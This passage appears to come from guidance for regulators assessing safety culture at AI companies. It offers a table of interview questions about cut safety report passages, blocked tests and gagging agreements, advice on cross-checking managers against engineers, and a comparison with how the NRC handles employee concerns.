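| What did managers cut from the last safety report? | A particular passage, and who removed it | Earlier drafts |
| Which test did you want to run but couldn't? | The test and what got in the way | Requests for staff or computing power |
| What have you signed that limits what you can say? | A copy of the agreement | Standard contracts and severance terms |

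The assessor should put these questions to managers and junior staff separately. If the head of safety says that anyone can stop a release, but five engineers can't name a person who has, the rule probably has little effect in practice. Some honest staff may have no delayed release to describe because their team found its problems early, which the assessor can check by looking at when the team found them.

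When someone raises a new concern, the NRC asks whether they have used their employer's programme for employee concerns, what response they got and why they came to the NRC. An AI regulator could ask the same questions to learn where the company's own channel had failed.
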